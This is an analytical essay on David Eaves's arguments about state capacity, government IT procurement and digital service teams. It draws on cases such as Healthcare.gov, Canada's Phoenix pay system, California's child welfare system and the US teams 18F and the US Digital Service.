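# David Eaves on state capacity, digital service teams and why government technology fails

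## David Eaves and the idea of state capacity in a digital age

David Eaves is a Canadian scholar of digital government, the study of how states use software to run themselves and serve the public. He teaches at University College London, where he is also co-deputy director of the Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose. His main claim is that governments fail at technology mainly because they employ too few people who can judge, buy, build and run it. Eaves thinks governments should buy most of their software, but keep enough skilled staff to understand what they are paying for and to build things themselves when that makes sense.

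Eaves came to the subject through open data, the practice of publishing government datasets for anyone to reuse. In *About David*, he recounts helping to draft Vancouver's open data motion in 2009 as an adviser to the mayor. To show people why they might care, he blogged about the city's rubbish collection. Vancouver's schedule moves by a day after a public holiday and does not move back, so a household with Tuesday collection switches to Wednesday until the next holiday. He and some others wrote a small program that emailed people a reminder, and it grew into a company, ReCollect. In *Reflections by David Eaves* (2026), a filmed interview from the Canada School of Public Service, he says the company eventually had about 50 staff and several hundred customers, mostly municipalities, serving areas with some 100 million residents. The founders sold it in about 2021.

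Eaves gained his experience as a supplier to government at ReCollect, where he was a co-founder and chief executive. Hundreds of cities can buy a waste-collection reminder in nearly the same form, so selling one is very different from replacing a national payroll system. He has worked on larger systems mostly as a teacher and adviser, at the Harvard Kennedy School from 2016 to 2022 and in London since then.

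### The basic terms

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do. If a government has decided to issue passports, for example, its capacity affects whether citizens wait three weeks or a year for one.

Procurement is the process and rules a government follows to buy goods and services. A city that wants a reminder service like ReCollect's will usually have to write down what it needs, collect several bids and check that nobody making the choice is related to a bidder. In *Government, Digital Services & IT Procurement Reform*, Eaves separates two purposes of these rules that people tend to confuse. Some rules exist to force sound technical decisions, such as choosing a product that is secure and that a blind person can use, and others exist to keep the process fair and free of corruption.

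A digital service team is a unit of technologists, designers and product managers who work inside government to improve or build its services. Alberta's health service had one in March 2020, when worried callers overwhelmed the province's health line. Over two days the team interviewed medical professionals, built a prototype questionnaire that told people whether their symptoms suggested Covid-19, and tested it with users. They launched it on the third day, and it received 300,000 hits in 24 hours. Ontario's team then asked for the code, had a local version running in three days, and later rewrote nearly all of the province's Covid-19 advice in simpler language, guided by usage data and complaints. Eaves and Tom Loosemore, of the consultancy Public Digital, told this story as a lesson in sharing code, but it also illustrates agile development, in which a team releases a small working version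 early and improves it in short cycles with evidence from users.

Eaves uses the phrase "minimum viable knowledge" for the least that public officials must know about technology to do their jobs well. The head of a benefits office, for example, needs to recognise when a new online form creates a privacy risk, know when to call in a specialist, and judge whether the specialist's answer is good enough, but she does not need to program. This example is based on one of the eight competencies for public managers that Eaves, Mergel and colleagues (2026) set out in *Teaching Public Service in the Digital Age*.

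Owning computers or having an IT department does not guarantee any of this. An IT department can keep every laptop and server in a ministry running while half the people who try to fill in the ministry's main application form fail to complete it. Eaves told the interviewer Devjani Roy (2021) that the governments which did best in the pandemic had invested "not just in IT but in Digital", by which he meant adapting services quickly and designing them around the people who use them. He gave no figures for this, and governments with digital teams may have been richer or better run to begin with, but the distinction between IT and digital is valid without that comparison.

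### How software became the way citizens meet the state

Eaves starts his history of government computing in the 1950s, with the census, followed by payments, personnel records and payroll. Governments built large single-purpose systems, and for about half a century these made back offices much more efficient. When the web arrived, most governments used it to publish information. A ministry's site might carry a photograph of the minister and some forms to print and bring to the counter. Eaves says people did not begin to transact with their governments online in any serious way until about 2005.

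The change matters because someone filling in a web form alone has no clerk to work around the computer system's faults. At a counter, a clerk can often do this, and the citizen may never learn that the system is clumsy.

This short version leaves out who did the computing, which Bastow, Dunleavy and colleagues (2000) describe for Britain in *The Advent of a 'Digital State' and Government-business Relations*. Up to the 1960s British agencies often designed large systems themselves and sometimes built them. Programmers were hard to recruit, and by the end of the 1970s agencies were turning to contractors. In the 1980s and 1990s ministers made outsourcing a policy. William Waldegrave, the minister responsible for the civil service, described IT development in 1994 as an area "from which it was best for the Government to withdraw". One trade estimate put the contracted-out share of civil service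 IT budgets at 23% in 1993 and projected 54% for 2000. National Savings, the state savings institution, transferred 4,000 of its 4,150 staff to Siemens in 1999.

So British departments were losing their technical staff just before the web made software the main way people deal with government. Eaves and colleagues blame this kind of outsourcing, in Britain and elsewhere, for a loss of state capacity. The timing is consistent with that. But Bastow and colleagues also report that departments outsourced partly because of several high-profile disasters with systems they managed themselves, so employing their own programmers had not been enough to prevent failure.

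Once a service runs on software, the software also limits policy. Eaves likes to quote Helen Margetts, a political scientist at Oxford, who argues that if an existing IT system can't support a goal, policymakers may have no feasible way to achieve it without a new investment that takes years. For example, if a parliament votes to adjust a benefit every month as a family's income changes, but the system that pays the benefit stores only one income figure per year, nobody can carry out the law. Neither money alone nor political will can fix this quickly.

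Old systems make the problem common. Dunleavy and Margetts (2023), in *Data science, artificial intelligence and the third wave of digital era governance*, note that many early government systems ran for decades and that some are still in use. They quote Britain's National Audit Office, which in 2023 called outdated IT "a major constraint" on modernising public services. *Rewiring the state* (2026), by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, still listed such systems among the main barriers.

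Margetts's point has limits, because computers have opened policy options as well as closing them. Bastow and colleagues note, for example, that the British government could not have created an electricity market in which rival suppliers share one grid without complex computer systems. They also observe that agencies largely decide for themselves whether a new system will change how they work or simply reproduce the old procedures. Some of the rigidity that officials find in their software therefore comes from what their predecessors requested.

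### The political argument

Around 2005, Eaves spoke to a meeting of Canadian federal technology chiefs. A consulting firm's annual ranking of governments had just moved Canada from first place to second, behind Singapore, and the mood was a little sad but mostly self-congratulatory. Eaves told them Singapore was the wrong competitor to look at, because no Canadian was ever going to get a service from its government. Canadians used Google and the travel site Kayak, and they judged everything else online by those sites, including their own government.

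Canada later fell in the rankings too, from third in the United Nations survey of 2010 to 47th in 2024, though its score hardly changed (0.8448, then 0.8452). That fits Eaves's guess that other countries improved more than Canada got worse, but the UN has altered the index over the years, so the two scores are only loosely comparable. Eaves would let private firms take the early risks with a new technology and have government follow within a few years, and he complains that it often takes decades. He doesn't ask governments to match Google or to experiment at public expense.

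He then moves from expectations to trust. He speaks of a "broken windows theory of government", after the idea in criminology that visible petty disorder invites serious crime. He argues that people who wait six to twelve months for a passport will not trust the same state to manage a pipeline.

The last step in Eaves's argument concerns people who no longer expect anything from government. President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in January 2025, with a mandate to cut spending and modernise federal technology. Eaves was struck by how many Americans supported it, including some whose lives depend on public benefits. He explains this with two scales, one from ineffective to effective government and the other from expensive to cheap. People who have ruled out effective government can only choose between an expensive bad government and a cheaper bad one, and they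 sensibly choose the cheaper one. He thinks the defenders of public services share some of the blame, because they avoid reform for fear of giving their opponents an opening, and the services stay bad.

These are hypotheses, and the published support for them is mostly assertion. Eaves and colleagues write that failures such as Healthcare.gov, the American health insurance site, and Phoenix, the Canadian government's pay system, eroded public confidence, but they cite earlier literature for this rather than measuring it themselves. *The legitimacy trap*, from the British think tank IPPR, describes a "doom loop" in which failing services and falling legitimacy make each other worse. *What Trump's Election Tells Us About the User Experience of Government*, an essay by a Democrat in TIME, comes close to Eaves's reading of DOGE. Its evidence is the election result and surveys showing low trust,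 which partisanship or a dislike of public spending could explain equally well.

Even a solid correlation between good services and high trust would not show which causes the other, since people who already distrust the government may describe the same passport office more harshly. None of these works includes a fair test, which would mean improving a service in some places before others and then asking residents about something unrelated, like the pipeline.

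There are also reasons to doubt that people are as resigned as Eaves suggests. Boswell, in *Encountering 'Broken' Public Services*, objects to the common picture of citizens as meek victims of failing services, and argues that they often push back and negotiate with the officials they deal with. In a panel recorded in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Rebuilding state capacity for inclusive economic transformation*, one speaker said that many civil servants she talked to had wanted some of what DOGE promised, because it might have removed the rules that kept them from serving the public. She added that they didn't get it. Those civil servants were hoping for a government that worked, which Eaves thinks DOGE's supporters had given up on. A handful of conversations with officials is weak evidence about the electorate, but it shows that DOGE could attract people for the opposite reason to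 the one he gives.

Eaves's case for capable staff does not depend on any of this, because taking a year to issue a passport is a failure whatever its effect on public opinion.

### Policy and operations

Eaves thinks governments tolerate services like that for so long partly because of status. He told the Canada School of Public Service that in many governments, the ambition is to be the person who whispers in the minister's ear. Having the right idea counts for more than making it happen, and he calls such governments "policy obsessed as opposed to being operations obsessed". His counterexample is ReCollect, where the idea fit in a blog post and almost all of the value came from the years of work that followed.

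He credits much of this to Jennifer Pahlka, founder of the civic technology group Code for America and author of *Recoding America*. Apolitical's *Why is government failing in the digital age* summarises her view that policy elites leave anything "operational in nature" to other people, and that work passes from one team to the next when a single mixed team should handle policy, delivery and evaluation together. Eaves and colleagues call policy and operations the two main castes of government. They trace part of the division to public works, where a road or bridge can follow a detailed plan from start to finish. Budgets still separate the money for building something from the money for running it, which treats software as finished once it launches.

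In Britain, for example, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found in June 2026 that the government had announced "a truly digital state" without a clear plan for getting there, and that its talk of saving £45 billion a year had damaged its credibility. By contrast, in the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Digital State Capacity After the Age of DOGE*, a group of American practitioners settled on the standard that the programmes Congress creates should reach every eligible person, which an official can check by counting.

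The slogan "operations obsessed" is slightly misleading, because neither Pahlka nor Eaves wants to put operations staff in charge and exclude policy staff. A team building an online unemployment benefit will discover rules that make no sense to applicants or that no form can express, and someone working with the team has to be able to get those rules changed.

### The case for restraint

Everything Eaves recommends would make government more powerful, and he has said so. He told Roy that governments needed to be "enormously careful about not enabling the leviathan", Thomas Hobbes's name for the all-powerful state. He took his remedy from *The Narrow Corridor*, in which Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty needs both a strong state and a society able to "shackle" it. Above all, he wanted to protect people's ability to dissent.

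Eaves admires countries where a citizen reports a change of address once and every department receives it. The danger is that the same connections between departments would let an official compile a file on a critic.

DOGE made the worry concrete. The order that created it renamed the US Digital Service, which the Obama administration had set up to improve federal services. Tech Policy Press' *DOGE Is Using AI To Centralize Government Power* (2025) called this a hijacking, in which the tools of a movement meant to strengthen democracy with technology were used to weaken it. Observing from India, Aiyar (2025) drew the general lesson in *DOGE lessons for the State capacity debate* that the pursuit of an effective state has to guard against a slide into authoritarianism.

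Eaves also has a more practical reason for restraint. In their 2020 article on the pandemic, he and Loosemore warned that migrants and other vulnerable people who distrusted a contact-tracing app would refuse to use it or try to fool it, leaving health authorities with bad data. A service like that depends partly on limits on what the state may do with information. Eaves has been less specific about what those limits should be. In the conversation with Roy, he named the things he wanted to protect, but no law, court or regulator that would protect them.

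## Why large government technology projects fail

Governments buy most of their large computer systems from outside suppliers, so people who want fewer failures often start with the rules for buying. Eaves used to be one of them. In October 2013, a few weeks after Healthcare.gov opened and broke down, Eaves (2013), in *Government Procurement Reform*, called procurement "borked" and complained that it left governments with a tiny handful of possible vendors and rigid systems that were expensive to adapt. Three years later he had come to think that the skill of the buyers mattered more. He made the case on 30 November 2016 in *Government, Digital Services & IT Procurement Reform* (2016), while preparing a Harvard course on Healthcare.gov. His argument has four steps:

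1. A large custom-built system is an adaptive problem, meaning that nobody knows its full shape at the start.
2. Procurement rules nevertheless ask officials to specify the whole thing in advance, as if they were buying pencils.
3. Rules can standardise a process so that an auditor can check whether officials followed it, but they cannot supply the judgement to tell whether a supplier will cope with surprises.
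4. The competence of the people doing the buying therefore affects the result more than reform of the rules would.

Eaves applies the word "adaptive" to nearly anything custom-built or costing more than $1 million. Price is a poor guide, because two thousand standard laptops cost more than that and are easy to specify. The term fits better for software that has to follow one organisation's rules and exchange data with other systems. Eaves told a 2019 Canadian hearing (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #135 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*) that signing someone up on Healthcare.gov took data from 12 federal agencies, and that negotiating the agreements to share it took about a year and a half. A contractor could not have specified the outcome of those negotiations at the start.

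The pencil comparison describes what officials usually do, and Public Digital's *Modernising procurement* reports the same pattern in Britain, where officials turn policy into a list of technical requirements and suppliers bid to deliver it. But the law often doesn't require this. In *Don't believe the hype*, Eaves (2017) borrows a distinction from Jennifer Pahlka and Erie Meyer between "red rules", which are in the law, and "blue rules", which are lore that officials mistake for law. The belief that a government may not buy agile development is a blue rule. The US Digital Service wrote the TechFAR handbook to help contracting staff tell the two apart. The distinction helps Eaves's case, because a better-informed buyer can drop a blue rule without waiting for new legislation.

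Eaves is too quick to dismiss what rules can do. Rules can't replace judgment about a supplier, but they can force officials to collect evidence. They can require officials to run a new system in one department before switching over the rest, or to let an outsider review the decision to launch. The people writing these rules don't need to know anything about the particular software.

Eaves bases his case for skilled buyers mostly on experience. He used to be a vendor, and he says vendors want a knowledgeable customer more than anything else. He adds that no founder of a technology company would leave its technical choices to procurement officers. Such buyers are scarce in the British government. The National Audit Office's *Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025) lists 15 people in the central commercial service working on the government's 19 strategic digital suppliers, and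 4 more in the central digital office. Departments were buying about £9 billion of digital goods and services a year through central agreements. Resets and the need to run old systems longer than planned had added £3 billion to the costs of five programmes the auditors examined, though nobody knows how much of that a larger staff would have saved.

### How many projects fail

Eaves opens the 2016 essay with "conservative estimates" that over half of all IT projects miss their deadline or budget, but he names no study. *Technology and government* (Waldo 2016), a blog post from the same month by a Harvard computer scientist whose seminar Eaves had just visited, lists three similar figures for government projects: 72% in trouble in 2009, 70% failing, and only 6.4% successful.

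The 6.4% comes from the Standish Group, an American research firm that in 2013 looked at 3,555 projects with labour costs of at least $10 million. Standish classed another 52% as "challenged" and 41% as failures. Its surveys are also the most likely source of Eaves's "over half", though he may have drawn on something else.

The Standish figures are weak evidence. Standish counts a project as a success only if it finishes on time, on budget and with the features its managers first planned. Two Dutch researchers, Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef, pointed out in 2010 that this mostly measures how well managers forecast, and that Standish keeps its data private. The measure also fits badly with Eaves's argument. If nobody can specify a system in advance, a good team will change the plan as it learns, and Standish will rate the project lower for it. Later in the essay Eaves writes of solutions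 that "fail 50% of the time", which is a much stronger claim than that half are late or over budget.

Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier of Oxford reported in 2011 that 1,471 IT projects had run over budget by an average of 27%, which is manageable. But one project in six had an average overrun of 200%. A government with a large portfolio of IT projects should expect a few like these.

### The case for changing the rules first

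President Obama blamed federal procurement rules for Healthcare.gov's problems. Econlib (2013) quotes him explaining why his campaign's website had worked so much better: "I'm not constrained by a bunch of federal procurement rules, right?" In *Reflecting on Health Reform*, Blumenthal (2013), a former national coordinator for health information technology, agreed with him and thought federal purchasing could rank with toxic politics and lack of funding among the causes. Brookings' *How the Healthcare.gov mess happened and how to fix it* predicted billions more in waste unless the government reformed contracting.

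The reformers have a good reply to Eaves, because even a skilled buyer can choose only among the companies that bid. If the paperwork takes so long that small firms give up, an expert must pick from the same few suppliers as everyone else. Eaves accepts much of this. He writes that skill at navigating procurement sometimes matters more to a company's success than its product does, and in the Harvard Gazette's *So why did the state vaccine-reservation system crash?* he says that a request for proposals can easily take 18 months. But he answers that there are also many terrible vendors. If officials can't tell good technology from bad, making it easier to buy may just lead them to buy more of both.

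In 2016 Eaves still wrote that governments "definitely should" reform procurement, provided that they kept the rules against corruption and also invested in people. Six months later he called reform unnecessary and dangerous. He argued that once a legislature opens the law, the 100 largest federal IT vendors, which billed $88 billion in 2016, will have more influence over the new version than advocates of agile development. Public Spend Forum (2017), a procurement site, recommended the article as "required reading". But his earlier position is better, because lobbying is a reason to reform the law carefully, and leaving the law alone does nothing to shorten an 18-month process.

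### California's child welfare system

Eaves cites California's purchase of a new case management system for child welfare workers as proof that the existing rules leave room for good decisions. He says he has seen both terrible and inspired choices made under virtually identical rules, and he counts this among the inspired ones. Without needing to change any law, officials rewrote the request for proposals so that several vendors would compete for separate components and the successful ones would earn more work. Eaves doesn't name a bad purchase for comparison.

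He also praised the purchase before there was a system to evaluate, and the project has since run into problems. The California Department of Finance records that the state delivered several custom-built features in 2019, including a snapshot of a child's welfare history, and is now putting the new system on Salesforce, a commercial platform. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) puts the cost at around $2 billion through the 2026–27 budget year.

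The project had planned to switch five counties over first, in an August 2026 pilot. *Strategic Adjustment for CWS-CARES Readiness* (2025), published by CWDS, the state body that runs the project, announced that the pilot was "no longer feasible" because it would push the launch past the funding timeline. County staff got a simulation to practise on instead. In August 2026 the Marin County Board of Supervisors (2026) asked for a delay of six to eight months to protect child safety. The project's board settled on six weeks, moving the launch from 26 October to 7 December, according to CWDS's *Important Update* (2026). The day after the project board's decision, the counties received step-by-step instructions for 82 workarounds, according to CWDS's *Frequently Asked Questions*. CWDS's *CWS-CARES Public Library* dates the complete first version to May 2027.

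None of this proves that a single large contract would have done better, and the system may yet work well. But California's experience does little to show that one good buying decision can make a project succeed. If large systems are adaptive problems, someone has to keep making good decisions for the whole life of the project, which in California has been more than ten years.

### Healthcare.gov

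Eaves taught his Healthcare.gov course with Steve Kelman, a Harvard colleague, and Ryan Panchadsaram, a former White House technology official. They traced the project from the drafting of the law to the launch. Eaves concluded that procurement law had required none of the choices that led to failure, and official reviews mostly support him.

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 called for online health insurance marketplaces. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which knew much more about paying medical claims than about consumer websites, had to build the federal one. The health department's inspector general found in a 2016 case study that the project had no clear leader. Policy and technical staff worked apart, and policy decisions reached the builders late. CMS split the work across 60 contracts with 33 companies but gave none of them the job of making the pieces work together.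 The most prominent of these companies, CGI Federal, built the enrolment system.

CMS picked CGI Federal from a small group of firms that already held a general contract with the agency. The inspector general faulted CMS for checking the past performance of key contractors too lightly and for choosing a type of contract that made the government bear any cost increases. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the cost of CGI Federal's work grew from $56 million in September 2011 to more than $209 million by February 2014. The law allowed CMS to choose differently, though reformers could fairly answer that an agency in a hurry is tempted to reuse an old contract when the rules are slow.

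Contractors told Congress that they began testing the whole HealthCare.gov system, from creating an account to enrolling, only about two weeks before the launch. CMS also approved the site to operate before anyone had finished testing its security. The site opened on 1 October 2013 and was failing within hours. Visitors had to create an account before they could compare plans, and the account system couldn't handle the traffic. By CMS's internal count, six people enrolled on the first day.

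The White House then put one person, the former budget official Jeffrey Zients, in charge. CMS made QSSI, one of the existing contractors, responsible for coordinating the others. A small group of engineers from technology companies, including Mikey Dickerson from Google, joined them. By 1 December the teams had made more than 400 fixes, and CMS reported that the site was up more than 90% of the time, compared with 43% a month earlier. About 5.4 million people had chosen a plan through the site by the end of the first enrolment season.

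The rescuers worked under the same procurement law as the people who had failed, and mostly on the same code, so the rescue is the episode's best evidence for Eaves's view. The evidence is imperfect because the project gained presidential attention and a single boss at the same time as it gained the engineers. The government took the lesson about talent seriously enough to found the US Digital Service the following year.

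Eaves uses Dickerson's account of the rescue to explain what skilled people do that a minister may never notice. Dickerson arranges the work of running a reliable service as a pyramid, and a team has to start at the bottom:

- **Monitoring:** the team can see whether the service is working and where it is breaking. Healthcare.gov had very little of this when Dickerson arrived.
- **Incident response:** when something breaks, somebody knows that it is their job to fix it.
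- **Root-cause analysis:** the team finds out why it broke, so that the same fault doesn't return next week.
- **Testing and release:** the team checks changes before the public meets them.
- **Capacity planning:** the team estimates how many people will come and makes room for them.
- **Development and product:** engineers add features, and at the tip is the site that people actually use.

In the Harvard Gazette interview, Eaves describes only the bottom three layers of the pyramid and the tip; the others come from the version in Google's 2016 book on site reliability. He says a senior administrator looks at the pyramid from above and mostly sees the finished product, though a really gifted one will look two layers down. He was speaking after Massachusetts's vaccine booking site crashed in 2021, when hundreds of thousands of residents became eligible at once. In terms of the pyramid, the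 crash looks like a failure of capacity planning, which wins no votes and which people notice only when it goes wrong.

### Phoenix

Eaves and colleagues have listed Canada's Phoenix pay system among the failures that damaged public trust. But at the 2019 hearing in Ottawa, when an MP asked him about sharing data between governments, he used Healthcare.gov as his example. What follows extends his argument to Phoenix and is not his own analysis.

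Canada's government wanted to replace an old payroll system and save about C$70 million a year. It moved the pay work of 46 departments to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, and replaced roughly 1,200 pay advisers with about 550 staff. IBM won the contract in 2011 to adapt PeopleSoft, a commercial package, to more than 80,000 pay rules. According to the Auditor General's 2018 report, IBM estimated in 2012 that the work would cost C$274 million, but the department running the project had approval for only C$155 million. To fit the budget, its executives removed or postponed more than 100 of the 984 planned functions, including retroactive pay, rather than ask for more money or stop the project.

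The auditor, Michael Ferguson, told MPs in June 2018 that the department had also cut back testing and dropped a planned pilot, according to testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca. He said executives had ignored obvious signs that Phoenix could not yet pay people correctly and that neither the pay centre nor the other departments were ready. He called it "an incomprehensible failure of project management and project oversight". At another hearing, also reproduced on openparliament.ca, the deputy minister, Marie Lemay, conceded that cancelling the pilot "was not a good decision". Phoenix went live in early 2016, and the Standing Senate Committee on National Finance later reported that pay problems had affected more than half of the government's 290,000 public servants.

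The evidence points mainly to weak management by the government rather than to outsourcing. IBM did much of the building, and its fees grew a great deal, but it gave the government a realistic price, and government executives decided to build less. The pay advisers whose experience the government lost were its own employees, and their work went to other public servants.

The Phoenix pay system fits the rest of Eaves's argument less neatly. Few government software problems can be specified as fully as payroll, and the department had a list of 984 functions before it started cutting. The unknowns lay more in the reorganisation, such as how quickly new staff in Miramichi could learn the work. People also kept warning the executives, so the failure wasn't simply due to a lack of information. A capable buyer in a case like this needs the authority and nerve to postpone a launch, as well as technical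 knowledge. Ferguson recommended a rule requiring independent reviews of the decision to proceed on government-wide IT projects, which would probably be useful.

Repairs and extra staff have since cost billions of dollars, and the backlog still stood at hundreds of thousands of transactions in 2025. That year the government chose Dayforce, another commercial product, as the replacement. Ferguson's successor, Karen Hogan, tabled an audit of the modernisation effort in March 2026 and discussed it with a House of Commons committee. Changing the product does not remove the 80,000 pay rules, so someone in government has to decide which of them to simplify before anyone programs them again.

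### Private firms fail too

Eaves thinks companies also make a mess of large IT projects, but that failure has different consequences in government. He told the Harvard Gazette that innumerable private companies have failed at digital technology, and that we don't talk about them because "they don't exist anymore". His example was Kodak, which helped to invent digital photography. (Kodak still exists, but it went through bankruptcy and is now much smaller.) Comparisons between governments and successful firms therefore leave out the firms that failed. He also told the Canada School of Public Service that a failing firm goes bust and a better one takes its place, whereas nobody should want a government to collapse so that someone can build a new one.

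Failures of private technology projects help Eaves's case against procurement reform. Companies don't have to follow public purchasing law, so if they fail about as often as governments, the law can't be the main cause. These failures are harder to reconcile with his case about talent, because companies can pay more for engineers and still fail. According to Waldo, Eaves responds by separating technology companies from all others, on the view that a bank or a retailer may be nearly as short of good technical judgement as a ministry.

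Waldo's own experience fits that. In about 30 years in the software industry, he never worked on a project that failed because the team couldn't get the system to work, and he thinks this is because his managers cared more about who was on a project than about which process it followed. He guesses that very good teams succeed at least 85% of the time, though he admits he has no numbers. A reader, Curtis Wilcox, replied that talent is limited and that a good process helps ordinary staff get things done. A government that has to run hundreds of systems can't staff them all with the people who rescued Healthcare.gov. Wilcox's advice was to "buy what you can, build what you must", and he pointed out that most of the successes Waldo cited from Harvard's own IT department involved moving to proven products instead of developing new ones.

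## Digital service teams and the choice between building and buying

Eaves's own position is close to Wilcox's. He set it out most precisely after the American government closed 18F, one of its digital service teams, in March 2025. He wrote *Learning From the Legacy of 18F* with Hillary Hartley, who co-founded 18F and later ran Ontario's digital service. Eaves and Hartley (2025) write that governments should buy most of their technology but keep the ability to build, because building is sometimes the right choice and because that ability gives them leverage over suppliers. They also want agencies across government to employ their own skilled people, so that the expertise isn't all in one central team.

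Being able to build software gives an agency leverage over suppliers' prices. When a company bids to build a benefits website, an agency with no engineers can only compare its price with the other bids, which may all be too high. A team that has built something similar can estimate what the work should cost, and the agency can walk away. In a podcast by Frazier, Hartley and colleagues (2025), *Hillary Hartley and David Eaves on 18F, Its Origin, Legacy, and Lesson*, Eaves adds that building some things keeps staff good enough to judge the people they outsource to. This is plausible, but he and Hartley don't name a negotiation in which the threat to build brought a price down. The threat also has to be believable, and a team of 30 would struggle to convince the supplier of a national payroll system that it could build a replacement.

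Eaves speaks warmly of teams that build things, but he doesn't want government to write all its own software. That would tie up scarce engineers on products that many companies sell, such as email or accounting. He doesn't want a central team that only gives advice either, because it can tell a department that its contract is bad but has no working alternative to offer. Even 18F's executive director, Aaron Snow, hoped to build less. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of 18F* (2016) quotes him as wanting to offer platforms and training to other agencies, "but not actually engaging in build".

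### Three ways to set up a team

| | Government Digital Service (UK) | US Digital Service | 18F (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 2011, in the Cabinet Office | 2014, in the White House | 2014, in the General Services Administration (GSA) |
| Mandate | Run GOV.UK and set standards for online services | Rescue important projects in trouble | Help agencies that asked for it |
| Funding | Central budget | Money from Congress, with some fees near the end | A loan, repaid through fees from agencies |
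| Power | Could block departments' technology spending | The president's backing | Persuasion |

The Government Digital Service (GDS) had the most formal power. The Bennett School at Cambridge (2018), introducing an essay by the service's former strategy director, says GDS had "real power to control and direct government technology spending". A department that wanted to sign a large IT contract first had to convince a team at the centre of government that knew roughly what the work involved and could veto the purchase.

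Eaves and Hartley compare the US Digital Service to the Marine Corps, because it had political cover from the White House, leaned towards engineering and sometimes turned up uninvited. They compare 18F to the Peace Corps, because it worked only with agencies that wanted it and cared more about design. 18F often began with a "discovery sprint", a couple of weeks spent talking to users and trying to understand the problem before proposing anything. A Department of Transportation employee told Eaves about the effect of this approach. The department wanted shipping companies to share data voluntarily so that it could predict backlogs at the ports. Its staff were regulators, used to giving orders, and 18F had taught them how to make something that companies would choose to use.

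Eaves and Hartley admit that the two American teams sometimes clashed, but think they came to complement each other: the US Digital Service handled emergencies and 18F prevented later ones. Nobody can count the emergencies that 18F prevented. People who worked in these teams have described them less favorably. The Federation of American Scientists' *What We Recommend for Building Better Digital Service Teams, Initiatives, and Results* draws on group discussions with more than 100 people from the field, who described confusion between the federal teams and competition for limited resources.

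### From advice to infrastructure

The most original part of Eaves and Hartley's account is a path of five steps by which they think 18F turned small consulting jobs into systems for the whole government. Cloud.gov, a platform on which agencies can run their websites and applications, is a good example:

1. **Consulting.** 18F helps individual agencies with individual projects, such as a new website.
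2. **Finding patterns.** Its staff notice that one project after another gets stuck on the same security, privacy and accessibility requirements.
3. **Publishing advice and tools.** They write guides that anyone can use, and release the US Web Design System, a kit of design guidance and code for government websites.
4. **Building a product.** They create Federalist, which lets an agency launch a website that already meets the requirements.
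5. **Running infrastructure.** 18F hands its most useful products to its parent unit, the Technology Transformation Services, which runs them for everyone. Federalist eventually became a feature of Cloud.gov.

The path is a reason for one team to both advise and build, since its engineers learn from the advisory work what is worth building. Eaves says he has seen almost nothing like it elsewhere and doesn't think the founders planned it. He told the podcast's host that it would be his main reason for starting 18F again.

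Eaves and Hartley write that compliance made even a one-page federal website cost $3–5 million or more, and that Federalist, a shared platform, reduced the cost of creating one to "virtually nothing". They don't explain the figures. Running and securing a shared platform also costs money, so taxpayers save less than the agencies do. But it makes sense that sharing a platform would save money, because the government does the expensive compliance work once instead of for every site.

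These tools spread through legislation as well as persuasion. In 2018 Congress passed a law requiring new federal websites to follow GSA's standards, which gave agencies a strong reason to adopt the Web Design System.

### What the auditors found

Eaves and Hartley also claim that CALC, an 18F tool for comparing contract prices across agencies, has saved hundreds of millions of dollars by steering officials to cheaper vendors. They don't say how anyone calculated this figure. To check it, an auditor would have to compare what officials paid using CALC with what similar officials paid for similar work without it. Neither writer is a neutral judge, since Hartley co-founded 18F and Eaves had trained many of the people who started it.

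The inspector general's 2016 evaluation covered 18F's own finances and did not measure how much 18F saved other agencies. Between its launch in March 2014 and June 2016, 18F spent $81.7 million and earned $50.1 million, a loss of about $31.7 million. Its managers had forecast revenue of $84.2 million for the 2016 financial year, but 18F had earned only $27.8 million after three quarters. They had increased the staff from 33 to 201 in two years.

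The inspector general complained that 18F staff spent only 48% of their time on work that clients paid for. That was close to the 50 to 53% at which 18F had planned to break even, so the missing hours can explain only a small part of its loss. GSA's leaders replied that many new ventures lose money at first, which is fair, although 18F had just pushed back its break-even date from 2019 to 2020.

The evaluation's examples of unpaid work include a set of cards explaining 18F's methods, which took 1,413 hours, worth about $236,000 at 18F's usual rates. The inspector general treated the cards as a drain on income. On Eaves and Hartley's path, they belong to the third step, in which a team writes down what it has learned so that others can use it. No single client has much reason to pay for this work, so a team that has to recover its costs from clients will always find it hard to justify.

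Eaves and Hartley also see an advantage in cost recovery, because a team that has to sell its services must show that they are worth buying. That test was weaker for 18F because GSA, its own parent agency, accounted for about a third of the value of its agreements. Selling also took time, with each agreement needing 35 to 65 days of paperwork. 18F's staff had logged hours on 50 projects before the agreements were final, at the risk that 18F would never be paid. Eaves and Hartley conclude that such teams need some core funding and a mandate, because the need to sell sometimes kept 18F away from the most important problems.

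Some of 18F's failures were unrelated to its funding. The GSA Office of Inspector General announced in *GSA OIG Issues New Report on 18F's Noncompliance* (2017) that 18F had "routinely disregarded and circumvented" basic security policies. In a separate report to the federal office that handles whistleblower complaints, GSA concluded that the fund supporting 18F was a proper source of money, but that the leaders of 18F's parent unit had committed "gross mismanagement". GSA's *18F Corrective Action Plan* lists new controls on timekeeping and internal projects.

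Eaves and Hartley mention Login.gov, a shared login for federal services that began at 18F, only as a bet with "uneven success". In March 2023 GSA's inspector general found that GSA had told agencies that Login.gov met a federal standard for verifying identity when it did not. The standard required comparing a person with their documents, by biometrics or face to face, and Login.gov did neither. GSA had billed those agencies more than $10 million. 18F's parent unit was running Login.gov by then, so the failure came at the final stage, where Eaves and Hartley expect a more bureaucratic organisation to make a product reliable.

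### Shared components and shared code

Login.gov is a shared component, and Eaves argues for building more of them. He told the Canada School of Public Service that nearly every government service has to check who someone is, take payments and send reminders. Most services have their own system for each of these, sometimes several within one department, and "we pay for it over and over and over again". With shared components, a team launching a new benefit can reuse existing login and payment systems and build only what is specific to that benefit.

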